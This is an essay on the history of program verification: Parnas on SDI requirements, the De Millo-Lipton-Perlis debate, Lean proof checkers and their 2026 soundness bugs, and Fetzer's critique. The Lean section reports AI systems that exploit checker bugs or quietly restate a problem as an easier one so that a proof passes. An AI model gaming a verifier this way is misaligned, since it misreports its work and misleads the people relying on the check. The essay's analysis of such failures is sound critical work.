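Parnas knew how hard it is to write down requirements because he had done it in much easier circumstances. In 1977, the managers of two Navy laboratories asked him to show that the methods academics recommended would work on real military software. He was to rebuild an existing Navy program so that the Navy could compare the two versions. The managers expected this Software Cost Reduction project to take two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985.

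In *Specifying Software Requirements for Complex Systems*, Heninger (1980) describes the first step, which she worked on with Parnas and two others. The program ran on the Navy's A-7 aircraft, where it calculated the plane's position and signaled the pilot when to release weapons. It had about 12,000 instructions and exchanged data with 22 devices, such as sensors and cockpit displays. The new version had to meet the same requirements as the old one, but no document listed them.

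The team had a working program and experienced maintainers to ask, and still found the job surprisingly difficult. None of the existing documents was entirely accurate. Different people gave different answers to the same question, and the team had to experiment with the system to settle some questions. The finished document was 500 pages long and took about 17 person-months of work.

Much of this work was finding questions nobody had thought to ask. For example, the team asked what signal the computer receives while the pilot is turning a six-position cockpit switch from one position to the next. It receives the same signal as for "off". The team then asked the same question about every switch. They also used tables whose conditions had to cover every case without overlapping, so that gaps and contradictions would be easy to spot.

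The team drew up a long list of fundamental assumptions that they thought would never change and showed it to several of the system's maintenance engineers and programmers, who rejected all but four. One of the rejected assumptions was that the computer would calculate weapon release for only one target at a time. This was true of the current program but might not be true of a later one.

Parnas concluded from the project that complete and precise requirements documents are possible. Making the decisions that go into them is hard, and people often can't do it until they have a system to try out. He writes that it is easy to determine the requirements in advance "only when we have built a similar system before". The team had unexpected difficulty isolating the mathematical model of the earth's shape in one part of the program, because nobody had designed anything like it before.

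By 1985, the project had shown only part of what Parnas hoped it would. He could say that the team had applied the methods for stating requirements and specifying the program's parts, but not yet that these methods led to reliable code that was fast and compact enough for the aircraft.

### How this differs from Smith's argument

Smith would have objected to the word "complete". The A-7 document defines one input as the height above the ground as determined by the radar altimeter, so a proof based on that definition would concern the altimeter's reading, not the actual height. But Parnas meant only that the document specifies what the program must do in every situation it distinguishes, which it can do even if the altimeter is faulty.

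Navy engineers had other ways to find out about the altimeter. Parnas notes that even minor changes to the software of military aircraft required ground tests and then flight tests, which could come close to battle conditions. Bugs still turned up in battle, and people fixed them in the field. Helicopters carried programmers out to ships, and in Vietnam, debugging notes covered the walls of trucks that held computers. In Parnas's view, this kind of experience connects a specification with the world, and SDI's engineers would not have it.

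Smith's argument therefore applies to every computer that acts on the world, including one that runs a traffic light, while Parnas's applies only to systems without a precedent. Traffic engineers have built thousands of traffic lights and can learn from what went wrong with earlier ones. In principle, Parnas's objection could stop applying if people gained the relevant experience, but he did not expect that to happen soon. He wrote that he could not build the SDI system even with all the resources he wanted, and that he didn't expect another 20 years of research to change this.

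Safeguard, a missile defense the United States had already built, offered little help in specifying a new one because it had never faced an attack. Its builders could pass on what they knew about writing the software but very little about how an enemy would try to defeat it. They may not even have settled what the system should do. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, an interview with a Canadian peace magazine, Parnas (1987) recalls that Safeguard would have fired nuclear-tipped missiles at incoming warheads. Its designers couldn't say when the explosions would take place over Canada, because the software ignored the border.

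### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy, who had helped to invent program proofs, thought the critics were claiming far more than they knew. In his July 1985 notes, *Computing for SDI*, he called the requirements for SDI's computers "completely undetermined". They depended on which devices would detect the missiles, distinguish them from decoys and destroy them, and those devices were still at the research stage. The estimate of 10 million instructions was therefore no better or worse than any other, and nobody could show that a program was impossible without knowing what it had to do.

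In *Statement on SDI* (1985), written that August, McCarthy added that no principle of computer science rules out 10 million or 100 million lines of correct code. His main example was AT&T's electronic telephone switching program. In a letter intended for members of Congress, McCarthy (1985) gave its size as 50 million lines, though he had put it at about 10 million in notes from a few days earlier. The program had 14,000 interconnections, compared with an estimated 4,500 for SDI, and it worked well from the moment AT&T turned it on. He proposed that SDI's builders prove parts of the program correct, check those proofs by computer, and simulate battles more demanding than a real attack.

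The telephone comparison answers the objection about size well, but it is a much weaker answer to the objection about specification. AT&T had been connecting telephone calls for generations, so its engineers knew what a switching program had to do, and most callers wanted it to work. In Parnas's terms, the system had plenty of precedent. McCarthy's letter also describes the telephone program as bigger and in many respects more complex than what SDI required, but he couldn't know that if the requirements were completely undetermined.

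McCarthy ended the letter by suggesting that the critics had a will to fail. That hardly fits Parnas, who had worked on military aircraft software for more than eight years and had not previously objected to defense research.

Parnas and McCarthy largely agreed on the main point about 1985. As Parnas said, if the requirements were unknown, there was nothing to prove a program against. McCarthy was right that this didn't make the software impossible. He expected the requirements to become known once the physicists had chosen their devices, which was reasonable for the defense's own equipment. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, later judged the planned architecture specific enough for a more detailed review.

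McCarthy addressed the enemy's equipment in a sentence of his notes, where he wrote that the programs must adapt to uncertainties in the models of the enemy's weapons. He thought this would make mathematical verification especially important. He proposed writing the simulated environment as a program too, so that a proof could cover the defense and its surroundings together.

Such a proof could be useful because it might show that the defense can handle every decoy whose weight, temperature and speed lie within certain ranges, which no series of tests could show. But somebody would still have to choose the ranges, and the attacker could build a decoy outside them. An adaptive program widens the ranges but does not establish whether they are wide enough. McCarthy's reply therefore refutes the claim that SDI software was impossible in principle, but not the claim that nobody would have had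 good grounds to trust it.

McCarthy noted that the defense would not have to be perfect to deter an attack. That is a fair answer to critics who demanded perfection, but it changes the requirement. Reagan had asked for a system that would make nuclear weapons obsolete. A defense that only makes an attacker less sure of success is easier to build, but it would leave the country relying on deterrence. In the *RISKS* forum, Shore pointed out that even if SDI worked perfectly, nobody could establish that it did, so it made no sense to promise to dismantle the missiles in exchange.

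### Building a precedent

The panel that Parnas had left offered a better answer than McCarthy's. In *Summer Study 1985* (1985), the Eastport Study Group concluded that the battle management software was feasible with technologies that could be developed within several years. Richard Lipton, who had joined in the attack on program proofs in 1979, was a member. The panel recommended proofs for a few critical modules, such as the code that releases weapons, but it did not expect verification to be sufficient and thought it more important to keep those modules simple.

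The panel agreed with Parnas that nobody had worked out what the military needed the system to do, and that military experience offered no clear precedent. It also accepted that people can predict whether a design is feasible only if they have built something quite similar. It proposed building several prototypes, starting at about 25 person-years each, and treating each one as an attempt to state the specification. When a prototype turned out to be wrong, the builders would revise it or start again.

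The panel also wanted the parts of the defense to depend on each other as little as possible. It estimated that tight coordination would improve performance by only about 20 percent in some cases. Without tight coordination, engineers could infer how the whole system would perform from tests of small parts. That inference works if the parts fail independently. In Moore's example of hidden missiles they don't, since the same trick may work against most of the platforms at once. Using a variety of designs, as the panel recommended, would help, but only if the designs didn't share the assumption that the enemy exploited.

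Prototypes would have given the builders some of the experience that the A-7 team got from a working program. The builders would have learned which questions to ask and found contradictions in their plans. They would not have faced a real attack, although the panel wanted teams of specialists to invent attacks for the simulations.

The argument went on for years. In May 1988, the Office of Technology Assessment reported that software problems gave the defense a significant probability of catastrophic failure, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, which disputed the finding. The United States never built the system, as Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, so neither side's prediction was tested.

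## The argument that nobody reads proofs of programs

Parnas predicted that nobody except its author would read a proof of SDI software. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had already made this objection central to their case against program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other people read, reuse and simplify its proof. They thought that nobody would do this for the proof of a program, and that program verification was therefore bound to fail. This reason for doubting a proof is separate from Smith's question about what a valid proof tells us about the world.

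### How a theorem earns trust

De Millo and colleagues begin by pointing out that published proofs often turn out to be wrong. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring countries differ. It stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. More recently, American and Japanese topologists announced contradictory results about the same mathematical object. The two groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. Then a third group reached the American result by a different method, and the Japanese group went back to reexamine its proof. In such cases, other mathematicians correct the errors, and formal logic plays little part.

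A mathematician with a new proof first explains it to colleagues at a blackboard. If they find it interesting, a draft circulates, referees read it, and a journal publishes it. The version that DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis presented under the same title at a conference in 1977 also describes how people then restate the theorem in their own terms, generalize it, use it in other proofs and connect it with other fields. For instance, when Paul Cohen announced a technique called forcing in 1964, very few logicians believed his proofs. Others recast the technique in algebraic terms, and by 1976 graduate students were learning it routinely.

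Few theorems get all this attention. Mathematicians publish about 200,000 theorems a year, by one estimate quoted in the paper, and they mostly ignore the complicated ones.

### Why program proofs would have no readers

The proof of the summation program is short enough to read, but proofs of practical programs are long but not deep. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who gives an automatic verifier a 300-line input and output package. Several hours later, the verifier produces a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". Nobody would explain such a proof informally to a friend. One group had proposed giving this kind of work to teams of "grunt mathematicians", which suggests that few other people wanted to do it. De Millo and colleagues concluded that people could believe such a proof blindly or not at all, because it could never gain credibility gradually.

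They also worried that people would take fewer precautions with programs they believed were verified. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, had written that they made no provisions for handling certain errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified. De Millo and colleagues called this the Titanic effect, in which the more certain designers are that a system cannot fail, the fewer safeguards they include and the worse any failure is.

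Supporters of verification sometimes conceded that most programs weren't worth verifying, but argued that a few critical ones were, such as air-traffic control and missile systems. De Millo and colleagues replied that high stakes would not make the proofs any easier to read.

A more promising defense was that the field was young. Researchers had started with small algorithms, such as finding a greatest common divisor. Since large systems are made of small programs, the proof of a large system should eventually be the sum of many small, readable proofs. De Millo and colleagues accepted the small proofs, but they compared the scaling argument to the idea that someone who has looked after a sleeping child for an hour is ready to raise a family of ten. They denied that real software is built from small programs in this way, and cited an estimate that more than half the code in any production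 system consists of user interfaces and error messages. The specifications are messy too. Computing the payroll of the French national railroad took more than 3,000 pay rates, including different ones for going uphill and downhill.

Real programs also change constantly. Altering one line can wreck a large system, and De Millo and colleagues saw no reason to believe that a proof would still hold after such a change. They also argued that programmers would learn little from each other's proofs, because one proof had no necessary connection with the next. In the conference version, they describe a fast method for searching text, which one of its inventors had proved correct and built into Berkeley's text editor. A system programmer who didn't understand the method replaced it with a much slower one.

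### The letters of 1979

The journal printed replies that November as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Many correspondents were delighted. Allan Pomerantz, a manager of business computing, called it the first article he had enjoyed there since joining the association in 1973. Richard Hill, who had worked on statistical software for ten years, couldn't recall a case in which a proof would have been useful. In his experience, the expensive errors were in the specifications.

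Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist at SRI, disagreed. He did not think a general election could decide whether a theorem was correct. Before Euclid, he wrote, geometers could only test a theorem on some diagrams, and before Floyd, programmers could only test a program on some cases. He compared a program without any demonstration of its correctness to a conjecture. Lamport pointed out that De Millo and colleagues had recommended the ordinary human standards of mathematics. He agreed, and proposed that the journal require people who published programs in it to convince readers that the programs worked. Its policy at the time covered indentation and comments but did not require any such demonstration. This is a good answer for programs short enough to publish, but it leaves open who would read 20,000 lines.

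W. D. Maurer of George Washington University replied point by point. Maurer disputed the claim that nobody ever runs to tell a colleague about a program proof, having done so personally. A fellow expert could not work out why a certain sorting program always stops. The program compares neighboring numbers in a list of 100. If two neighbors are in order, it moves forward one place. If they aren't, it swaps them and moves back one place, except at the start of the list, where it moves forward. Because the position i moves both forward and back, 100 − i doesn't shrink steadily, unlike n − i in the summation program.

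Maurer was a mile down the interstate when the answer came, and rushed back to the colleague's office. Let U be the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are out of order. Each swap lowers U by exactly 1. Now consider the quantity

2U − i + 99.

A step forward without a swap lowers it by 1. A swap followed by a step back also lowers it by 1, since 2U falls by 2 and −i rises by 1. A swap at the start of the list, followed by a step forward, lowers it by 3. The quantity is a whole number that can't be negative while the program is running, so the program has to stop.

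De Millo and colleagues answered that this proved their point. They said Maurer could enjoy thinking about an 11-line sorting program because it was compact, clean and interesting. They doubted he would give the same attention to a report-writing program in an accounting package, because the code of that kind they had seen was valuable but very boring.

Maurer had a stronger argument about scale and change. If a program consists of a main program and n subroutines, it needs n + 1 proofs. Each proof can rely on the specifications of any subroutines called, without reference to their code. Someone who rewrites one subroutine has to prove only that the new version meets the old specification, and the other proofs still hold. This is a reason to believe that a large proof can be built from small ones. The method works only if the specifications describe every way the parts affect each other,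 which is why shared memory causes so much trouble. It also helps less when the specifications keep changing.

Maurer responded to the argument that nobody reads proofs of programs by comparing a verifier with a compiler, the program that translates a programmer's text into machine instructions. People trust the compiler without reading those instructions. Maurer also discussed *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell needed three volumes to derive elementary mathematics from logic. De Millo and colleagues thought it showed that formal proof was hopeless in practice, but Maurer calculated that a computer could check all 1,907 pages in less than two hours, assuming 35 lines to a page and a tenth of a second for each line.

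Harvey Abramson asked who would verify the verifier. A second verifier would itself need verifying, and so on forever. De Millo and colleagues granted the point but did not think it made verification meaningless. They were more concerned about the lack of objective evidence that verification worked better than ad hoc testing. That was a fair complaint in 1979, when, by their account, nobody had yet verified a working system.

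### How a proof checker replaces the readers

Maurer's comparison with a compiler has held up well. A formal proof spells out every step, and a proof checker compares each one with a fixed set of rules, in the same way on line 19,000 as on line 1. The checker does not need to find the proof or understand the idea behind it, such as the invariant in the summation proof. If the two groups of topologists had written out their proofs formally, a checker could have found the bad step without a third group.

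Checkers now usually come as part of a proof assistant, software that also helps people write formal proofs. Lean is one of the most widely used. Its creator, de Moura (2026), describes it in *The State of Lean* as having a small trusted kernel, which is the proof checker. People can search for proofs with the much larger programs around the kernel, or with an AI system, without having to trust either, because the kernel should reject any bad step. They can also export the finished proof and run it through a separate checker that somebody else wrote.

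Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, recalls in *50 years of proof assistants* (2025) that many people still regarded the field as a joke in the early 1990s. In 1994, Intel's Pentium chip turned out to have a division error, and the recall cost the company nearly half a billion dollars. The error led John Harrison to write his doctoral thesis on verifying this kind of arithmetic, and Paulson dates the field's coming of age from these years. De Millo and colleagues had said that no payoff could make people read proofs of programs. They were probably right, but the recall showed that a proof could be worth a lot of money even if only a machine read it.

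De Millo and Lipton have not changed their minds. Computational Complexity's *I went to the ``debate'' about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021) reports on an online event that year. Its organizers billed it as a debate, but both speakers and the moderator agreed that the paper was right. Ladkin takes a middle position in a 2019 mailing-list post headed *Fetzer*. He accepts that formal proofs of programs are impenetrable, but doesn't think this is much to worry about.

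That seems right for programs. Mathematicians read proofs partly to catch errors and partly to understand why a theorem is true, and a checker only catches errors. Losing that understanding matters in mathematics, where the ideas in one proof often lead to the next theorem, but someone who uses payroll software mainly wants it to calculate pay correctly.

But people now have to trust the checker's code, the logic it implements and the definitions in the theorem, instead of trusting a proof's readers. This is an improvement, because a checker can get the scrutiny that De Millo and colleagues thought no program proof would get. Every proof in Lean passes through the same kernel, so thousands of people have a reason to care whether it works, and some of them read it, try to break it or write their own. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a checker for Lean written in Lean, with proofs that parts of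 it are correct. The work exposed one bug that could have let a false theorem through. It doesn't end Abramson's regress, since a Lean checker has to check those proofs too, but it gives people another chance to find mistakes in the kernel.

### The Lean bugs of 2026

In 2026, people found a series of such bugs in Lean's kernel. Logicians call them soundness bugs, and usually demonstrate one by getting the checker to accept a proof of "False", a statement that is never true. Any other statement can then be proved too. For example, if someone has proved that 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by any number k gives 0 = k, so all numbers are equal, and the summation program can be proved correct whatever answer it returns.

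Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI system from OpenAI, according to Lean's release notes of July 22, 2026. A malicious program could exploit the bug only while running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had cruder ways to cheat. The bug didn't affect comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking proofs that may be dishonest. The developers fixed the bug by making the kernel reject a kind of definition that contains free variables, which are variables that nothing has introduced.

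Three days later, a more serious bug produced a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Mathematicians have failed to settle it for decades. According to Openwall (2026), a computer security site, both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker, accepted the disproof. Ramana Kumar discovered the bug and Kiran Gopinathan reported it, according to Lean's notes of July 28.

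Lean lets users define new types with parameters. When a definition places one type inside another, the kernel builds an auxiliary type to handle the nesting. The kernel used to leave a parameter out of this auxiliary type if none of the type's fields mentioned it. It therefore never checked the expression the user had supplied for that parameter, and an ill-formed expression could lead to a proof of False. De Moura wrote in *Postmortem for Lean Kernel Soundness Bug 14576* that the mistake was in the implementation, not in Lean's logic. The developers pushed a fix an hour after the report, and the kernel now checks those parameters.

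Nanoda didn't have this bug, but the disproof also exploited an unrelated one in a week-old version of nanoda, which its maintainer had just fixed. Two independent checkers are unlikely to be wrong about the same proof by accident, but someone looking for flaws can write a single proof that exploits a flaw in each. The missile defense platforms in Moore's example had much the same weakness.

The search for further bugs continued through the summer. Lean's notes of August 10 list twelve changes to the kernel. They describe five as fixes for soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a sixth as possibly another. Two of those five bugs affected people who used comparator.

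Then Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using the company's internal AI systems, reported three more ways to prove False, which Lean's notes of September 14 describe:

- The kernel kept a record of expressions it had found equal and merged them into groups. If it had matched a with b and b with c, it treated a and c as equal, even where a direct comparison would have failed. Its answers therefore depended on what it had compared earlier, and a crafted proof could take advantage of this. It now records each pair separately.
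- When the kernel couldn't work out whether an expression was a proposition, it answered "no" and skipped a safeguard. It now rejects the expression. Nanoda accepted the bogus proof as well.
- Lean counts how many times a program refers to each piece of data, using a 32-bit counter. A proof could push the count past its largest value, so that it wrapped around like the sums on Hoare's toy machine. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, this led to a proof of False. Lean now freezes the data when its counter overflows.

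The developers also stopped Lean from building with older versions of an arithmetic library, because bugs in those versions could make Lean accept false results. So people who trust the kernel are also trusting the software it depends on.

A bug outside the kernel can be just as embarrassing. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying its blue checkmarks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. Andrew Wiles worked for years to prove the theorem, and the AI system Claude had written a vast proof of it. The security company found the flaw while trying out an AI system for code review. The flaw was in a function that cuts up strings of text, and Lean's September notes list a fix for a mismatch between the function's formal description and what it did when it ran.

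These bugs don't cast much doubt on ordinary proofs. Lean's developers say that the September ones all require deliberately constructed input, and matter only when a proof comes from an untrusted source. But AI systems now write many of the proofs that people want to check. Openwall quotes de Moura's comment on the Collatz case: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." An AI system that keeps trying until the checker accepts something could find such a bug without anyone intending fraud. AI systems also helped find several of the bugs that Lean's developers have since fixed, so it is probably harder now than in June to get a false proof past the kernel.

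Lean's developers have promised more testing and more independent checkers. One of these checkers, Lean's *Checker "kiota"*, is a new kernel that its developer wrote from scratch in a different language. It took about 37 minutes to accept Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but it failed to confirm a proof labeled "navier-stokes-euler", after the equations of fluid flow that several AI-written proofs addressed in 2026. Very large proofs may most need a second checker, and not every checker can handle them yet.

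### What people still have to read

Paulson has long thought that people worry too much about soundness bugs in theorem provers. In a mailing-list exchange with Schmalz and others about the provers' reliability, he wrote that he had seen many pieces of work spoiled by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties, but none by a soundness bug. The Collatz disproof is hardly a counterexample, since the checkers wrongly accepted it for only about three days and nobody seems to have built anything on it.

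A proof checker can't prevent the failures on Paulson's list, because it only establishes that a proof proves the statement it was given. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) shows how far that statement can be from the one a reader has in mind. In its example, two lines of Lean appear to prove that 1 + 0 = 0. The first line tells Lean to use multiplication wherever the plus sign appears between whole numbers. The second proves that 1 × 0 = 0, which is true, but Lean still displays it with a plus sign. The kernel has no bug here, and the official tools of the time didn't flag the proof, so a reader would have to look up what "+" meant to discover the problem.

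AI systems make a less obvious version of this mistake. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that a language model may restate a problem as an easier one without showing that the two are equivalent. The checker will correctly accept a proof of the easier problem. De Millo and colleagues similarly warned in 1979 that a proof that a program meets its specification has value only if people derived the program and the specification independently. If an AI system writes the program, the specification and the proof, somebody else needs to read at least the specification.

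How much reading that involves depends on the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Someone who knows Lean can compare that sentence with the formal statement in a few minutes, including the definitions of addition and powers, and leave the long proof to the checker. Software rarely has such a short specification. One for the French railroad's payroll would have to include all 3,000 pay rates. A checker can't detect a wrong rate in the specification, so someone who knows how the railroad pays its staff would still have to check them.

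## Fetzer's argument that physical machines cannot be proved correct

James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that a proof can't guarantee what happens when a program runs, even if a proof checker has accepted the proof and people have found nothing wrong with the specification. He argued that a computer is a physical object, and nobody can prove what a physical object will do. He wrote that the success of program verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

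Fetzer agreed with De Millo and colleagues that verification would fail, but he rejected their reasons. According to Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), Fetzer thought they had confused formal proofs with the proof sketches that mathematicians publish. Mathematicians discuss a sketch to decide whether there is a formal proof behind it. On this view, a formal proof can be valid even if nobody reads it, so Fetzer needed a different objection to verification.

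### Three premises and a conclusion

His argument runs as follows:

1. A proof gives certainty only about abstract objects, such as numbers and algorithms.
2. A running program is part of a physical system, in which one event causes another.
3. People can learn how a physical system behaves only from experience, and experience never makes them certain.
4. Therefore, no proof can guarantee what a running program will do.

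Fetzer uses "algorithm" to mean a logical structure, a procedure considered apart from any machine, and "program" to mean a causal model of that structure that a computer can execute. For example, the instruction s := s + i replaces one number with another in the algorithm, but executing it changes the electrical state of some memory cells. The new state represents the right number only if the circuits work.

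Fetzer drew a matching distinction between absolute and relative verification. Absolute verification is conclusive, but it applies only to abstract objects. Relative verification applies to physical things and can also use deduction, but some of its premises are claims about how those things behave, so its result is only as certain as the evidence for those claims. Smith used "relative" differently. A proof of what he called relative consistency compares two descriptions, so in Fetzer's terms it is absolute.

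The claim that experience never gives certainty is called the problem of induction. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, illustrates it with Bertrand Russell's chicken, which a man feeds every day until he wrings its neck. Similarly, a chip that has added correctly a trillion times might get the next sum wrong. But we can't be certain that the sun will rise tomorrow either, and we still make plans.

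William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young, three defenders of verification, wrote a summary of Fetzer's argument. The summary, which Barwise reports, concludes that people have little to gain and much to lose by trying to guarantee the reliability of programs when no guarantee is available. Fetzer called it reasonable, provided that supporters of verification believed its opening premise, that verification aims at a guarantee. The conclusion depends heavily on that premise, because verification could still be worthwhile if its supporters wanted something less than a guarantee, such as fewer bugs.

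### A sum that comes out negative

The summation program shows how a machine can behave differently from the algorithm it runs. The program's proof assumes ordinary arithmetic, but many programs use signed 32-bit integers, which run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. In Java, a result that is too large wraps around to the negative end of the range (Hähnle, 2022, *Program and Code*).

For n = 65,535, the program returns

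65,535 × 65,536/2 = 2,147,450,880,

which is correct and only 32,767 below the limit. For n = 65,536, the last pass adds another 65,536. The true sum is 2,147,516,416, which doesn't fit. Wrapping around subtracts 2³², or 4,294,967,296, so the program returns −2,147,450,880. This happens to be the previous answer with a minus sign in front.

Nothing has broken. The loop still stops after n passes, with i equal to n, and the algebra in the proof is still right. The mistake is assuming that the instruction s := s + i always puts the true sum into s.

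A better proof can deal with this by adding to the precondition that n is at most 65,535. Since s never decreases during a run, its largest value is the final one, which fits in 32 bits, so the original proof still holds with 32-bit arithmetic. Another way is to accept every n that fits in 32 bits and weaken the postcondition so that s only has to equal n(n + 1)/2 up to a multiple of 2³².

Hähnle notes that most verification tools let users treat integers as unbounded, although this is generally incorrect. The exact rules are awkward to work with. For example, doubling 1,073,741,824 as a signed 32-bit integer gives −2,147,483,648. Programmers usually intend a multiplication procedure only for numbers whose product fits, so they may not want a proof about what happens otherwise. Leaving those cases out is sensible as long as nobody later uses the procedure on larger numbers.

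But even the improved proof is about the arithmetic that the chip's designers intended. An actual chip may overheat or contain a defective transistor, and radiation can flip a bit of s halfway through the loop. A proof can only assume that none of this happens. Overflow is a good illustration of Fetzer's distinction between algorithm and program, but a proof can account for overflow, while no proof can guarantee that a bit won't flip.

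Hähnle accuses Fetzer of a fallacy: concluding that programs cannot be verified because code cannot be. Hähnle uses "program" for a mathematical object and "code" for what the machine executes. Fetzer used "program" for roughly what Hähnle calls "code", and he said that algorithms were suitable subjects for proof, so the accusation is mostly a disagreement about words. The two differ more over how much the gap between programs and code matters. Hähnle thinks the gap is small in practice, because the software that turns program text into running code introduces very few errors, and computers detect and correct errors in memory and communication. These claims are based on experience, and Fetzer said the evidence would have to come from experience.

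### The moon and the 46-cent chip

Smith describes a gap between a model and the environment, while Fetzer describes one between a program and the machine that runs it. The false alarm at Thule came from the gap Smith describes, and perfect hardware would not have prevented it. A faulty chip apparently caused the alarms of June 1980, which are an example of the gap Fetzer describes.

Fetzer's gap is usually easier to narrow. A manufacturer sells the same chip to many customers, so experience with it builds up quickly. Engineers can also run the same program on three computers and use the majority result. This would not have helped at Thule, because three computers with the same model would have made the same mistake about the moon. McCarthy conceded in his 1989 draft that machines sometimes fail, but added that we would be much better off if machine error were the usual reason programs did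 not meet their specifications.

Not every faulty chip is an example of Fetzer's gap, though. *Philosophical Aspects of Program Verification* (Fetzer, 1991), a later restatement of the argument, cites an October 1989 newspaper report that Intel's top-of-the-line chip was flawed. A proof about a chip's design might reveal a designer's mistake, which every copy would share, but it can't reveal a defect that the factory introduced into one copy.

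People easily confuse the two gaps, as happened in a discussion on Usenet, an early network of online forums. Fetzer (1990) began the discussion with *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*. Ralph Johnson of the University of Illinois cited a radiation therapy machine that had killed several patients. Johnson believed that it had emitted too much power after an operator entered too large a number. He would have put a limit in the one routine that turned on the power. He wrote that he would then know that the program could never issue a command for a fatal amount, and that only a hardware fault could defeat the limit.

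Nancy Leveson, an expert witness in two lawsuits about the Therac-25, corrected him. By her account, the machine released the correct radiation, but without the filter that should have reduced the amount reaching the patient. Johnson's routine could therefore have met its specification on flawless hardware and patients would still have died, because the specification didn't mention the filter, an example of Smith's gap. But Leveson blamed poor programming for the accidents, so a proof against a specification that did mention the filter might have been useful.

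### The letter of the ten

Fetzer's article appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in September 1988 and drew many letters. Barwise reports that one complained Fetzer had not gone nearly far enough. The most hostile came from ten researchers, most of them associated with verification. Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989) objected in *Editorial Process Verification* that Fetzer had misrepresented their goal. They said he wrote as if verification were supposed to provide an absolute guarantee of what a program does on real hardware, but he cited nobody who claimed this, and many technical papers carefully described the limits of proofs.

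They also thought he didn't know the field. He seemed to assume that people could verify only abstract programs in high-level languages, although researchers had applied formal methods to compilers, operating systems and hardware. He had written that assembly language programs, which consist of a machine's own basic instructions, did not lend themselves to verification, and the ten called this simply untrue. Finally, they argued that his reasoning would count equally against any research that analyzes programs without running them, which includes most of theoretical computer science.

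Fetzer answered that he had clearly identified the conception of verification he was criticizing as Hoare's, so he was attacking a straw man only if Hoare's position was one. He denied having concluded that verification was useless. He had argued that nobody should pursue it in the belief that it can guarantee a program's performance, since it can't. He accepted that the same applied to other research on programs, but only where people misunderstood the significance of the results.

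Fetzer partly conceded the point about assembly language. He wrote that his sentence "may be literally false", but that he had been discussing software of the kind found in cruise missiles, which can reprogram themselves on the way to their targets. Nobody could verify such a program before launch, because it would not yet exist. He also replied that compilers, operating systems and hardware were physical things, so any verification of them was relative.

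That last reply is correct about the machines but doesn't address part of the objection. Several descriptions lie between a programmer's text and the circuits, including the compiled instructions and the chip's design. Researchers can prove that each agrees with the next, and every such proof rules out some errors that would otherwise appear only when the program runs. The proofs have to stop at the chip's design, because the remaining step is to manufacture the chip. The ten had shown that proof can cover more than Fetzer's article suggested, but not that it can cover everything.

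The ten called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and accused the editors of abandoning their responsibility to the public by printing it. Fetzer called them "The Gang of Ten" and compared them to religious zealots. He suggested that they accompany the cruise missiles on future flights to demonstrate their methods.

Peter Denning, the editor in chief, defended the journal's procedure. The manuscript could have gone to John Rushby, the editor for dependable computing, or to Rob Kling, the editor for the social aspects of computing. It went to Kling because Fetzer presented it as a philosophical treatment of verification and social processes. Kling got reviews from four well-known computer scientists, and he and the reviewers took Fetzer through four rounds of revision before he recommended the article. Denning said that this was more rigorous than the association's policy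 required. This procedure answers the charge of carelessness, although Denning did not say whether any of the reviewers worked on verification. He also announced that Rushby was organizing a special section on the field's best work, and credited Fetzer's article with prompting it.

### Who had claimed a guarantee

Whether Fetzer attacked a straw man depends largely on what Hoare had written. Rapaport (2012), in *Can Programs Be Verified?*, collects the main statements. Hoare called programming an exact science because people could in principle deduce "all the consequences of executing" a program in any given environment from its text. That sounds like the position Fetzer described. But Hoare also wrote that once people had established the correctness of the program, the compiler and the hardware with mathematical certainty, they could predict the results "with a confidence limited only by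 the reliability of the electronics". Hoare therefore conceded much of Fetzer's point in his 1969 paper, 19 years before Fetzer made it.

Others had been more explicit. Charlie Martin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued with Fetzer on Usenet for weeks. In the exchange headed *What's Right and Wrong About Charles Martin's Position* (1990), Martin quotes two books he had at hand. Berg and colleagues wrote in a 1982 textbook that there is no "bottom line" at which anyone can show that running a program is guaranteed to produce the desired effect. In a 1985 volume co-edited by Hoare, Donald Good, later one of the ten, wrote that the mathematical approach "offers no absolutes" and listed the ways in which a proved program might still misbehave, including hardware malfunction.

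Martin complained that Fetzer's point was as widely known as the fact that ice melts. But he admitted that Hoare had claimed in print that a proved program needs no tests, which Martin called folly. McCarthy, too, described the goal of verification as eliminating tests on cases. So at least two of the field's founders had made claims that Fetzer's argument counts against, though its textbooks had not. Fetzer told Martin that he was attacking Hoare's position, not the verification community, but his article's title and abstract refer to program verification in general.

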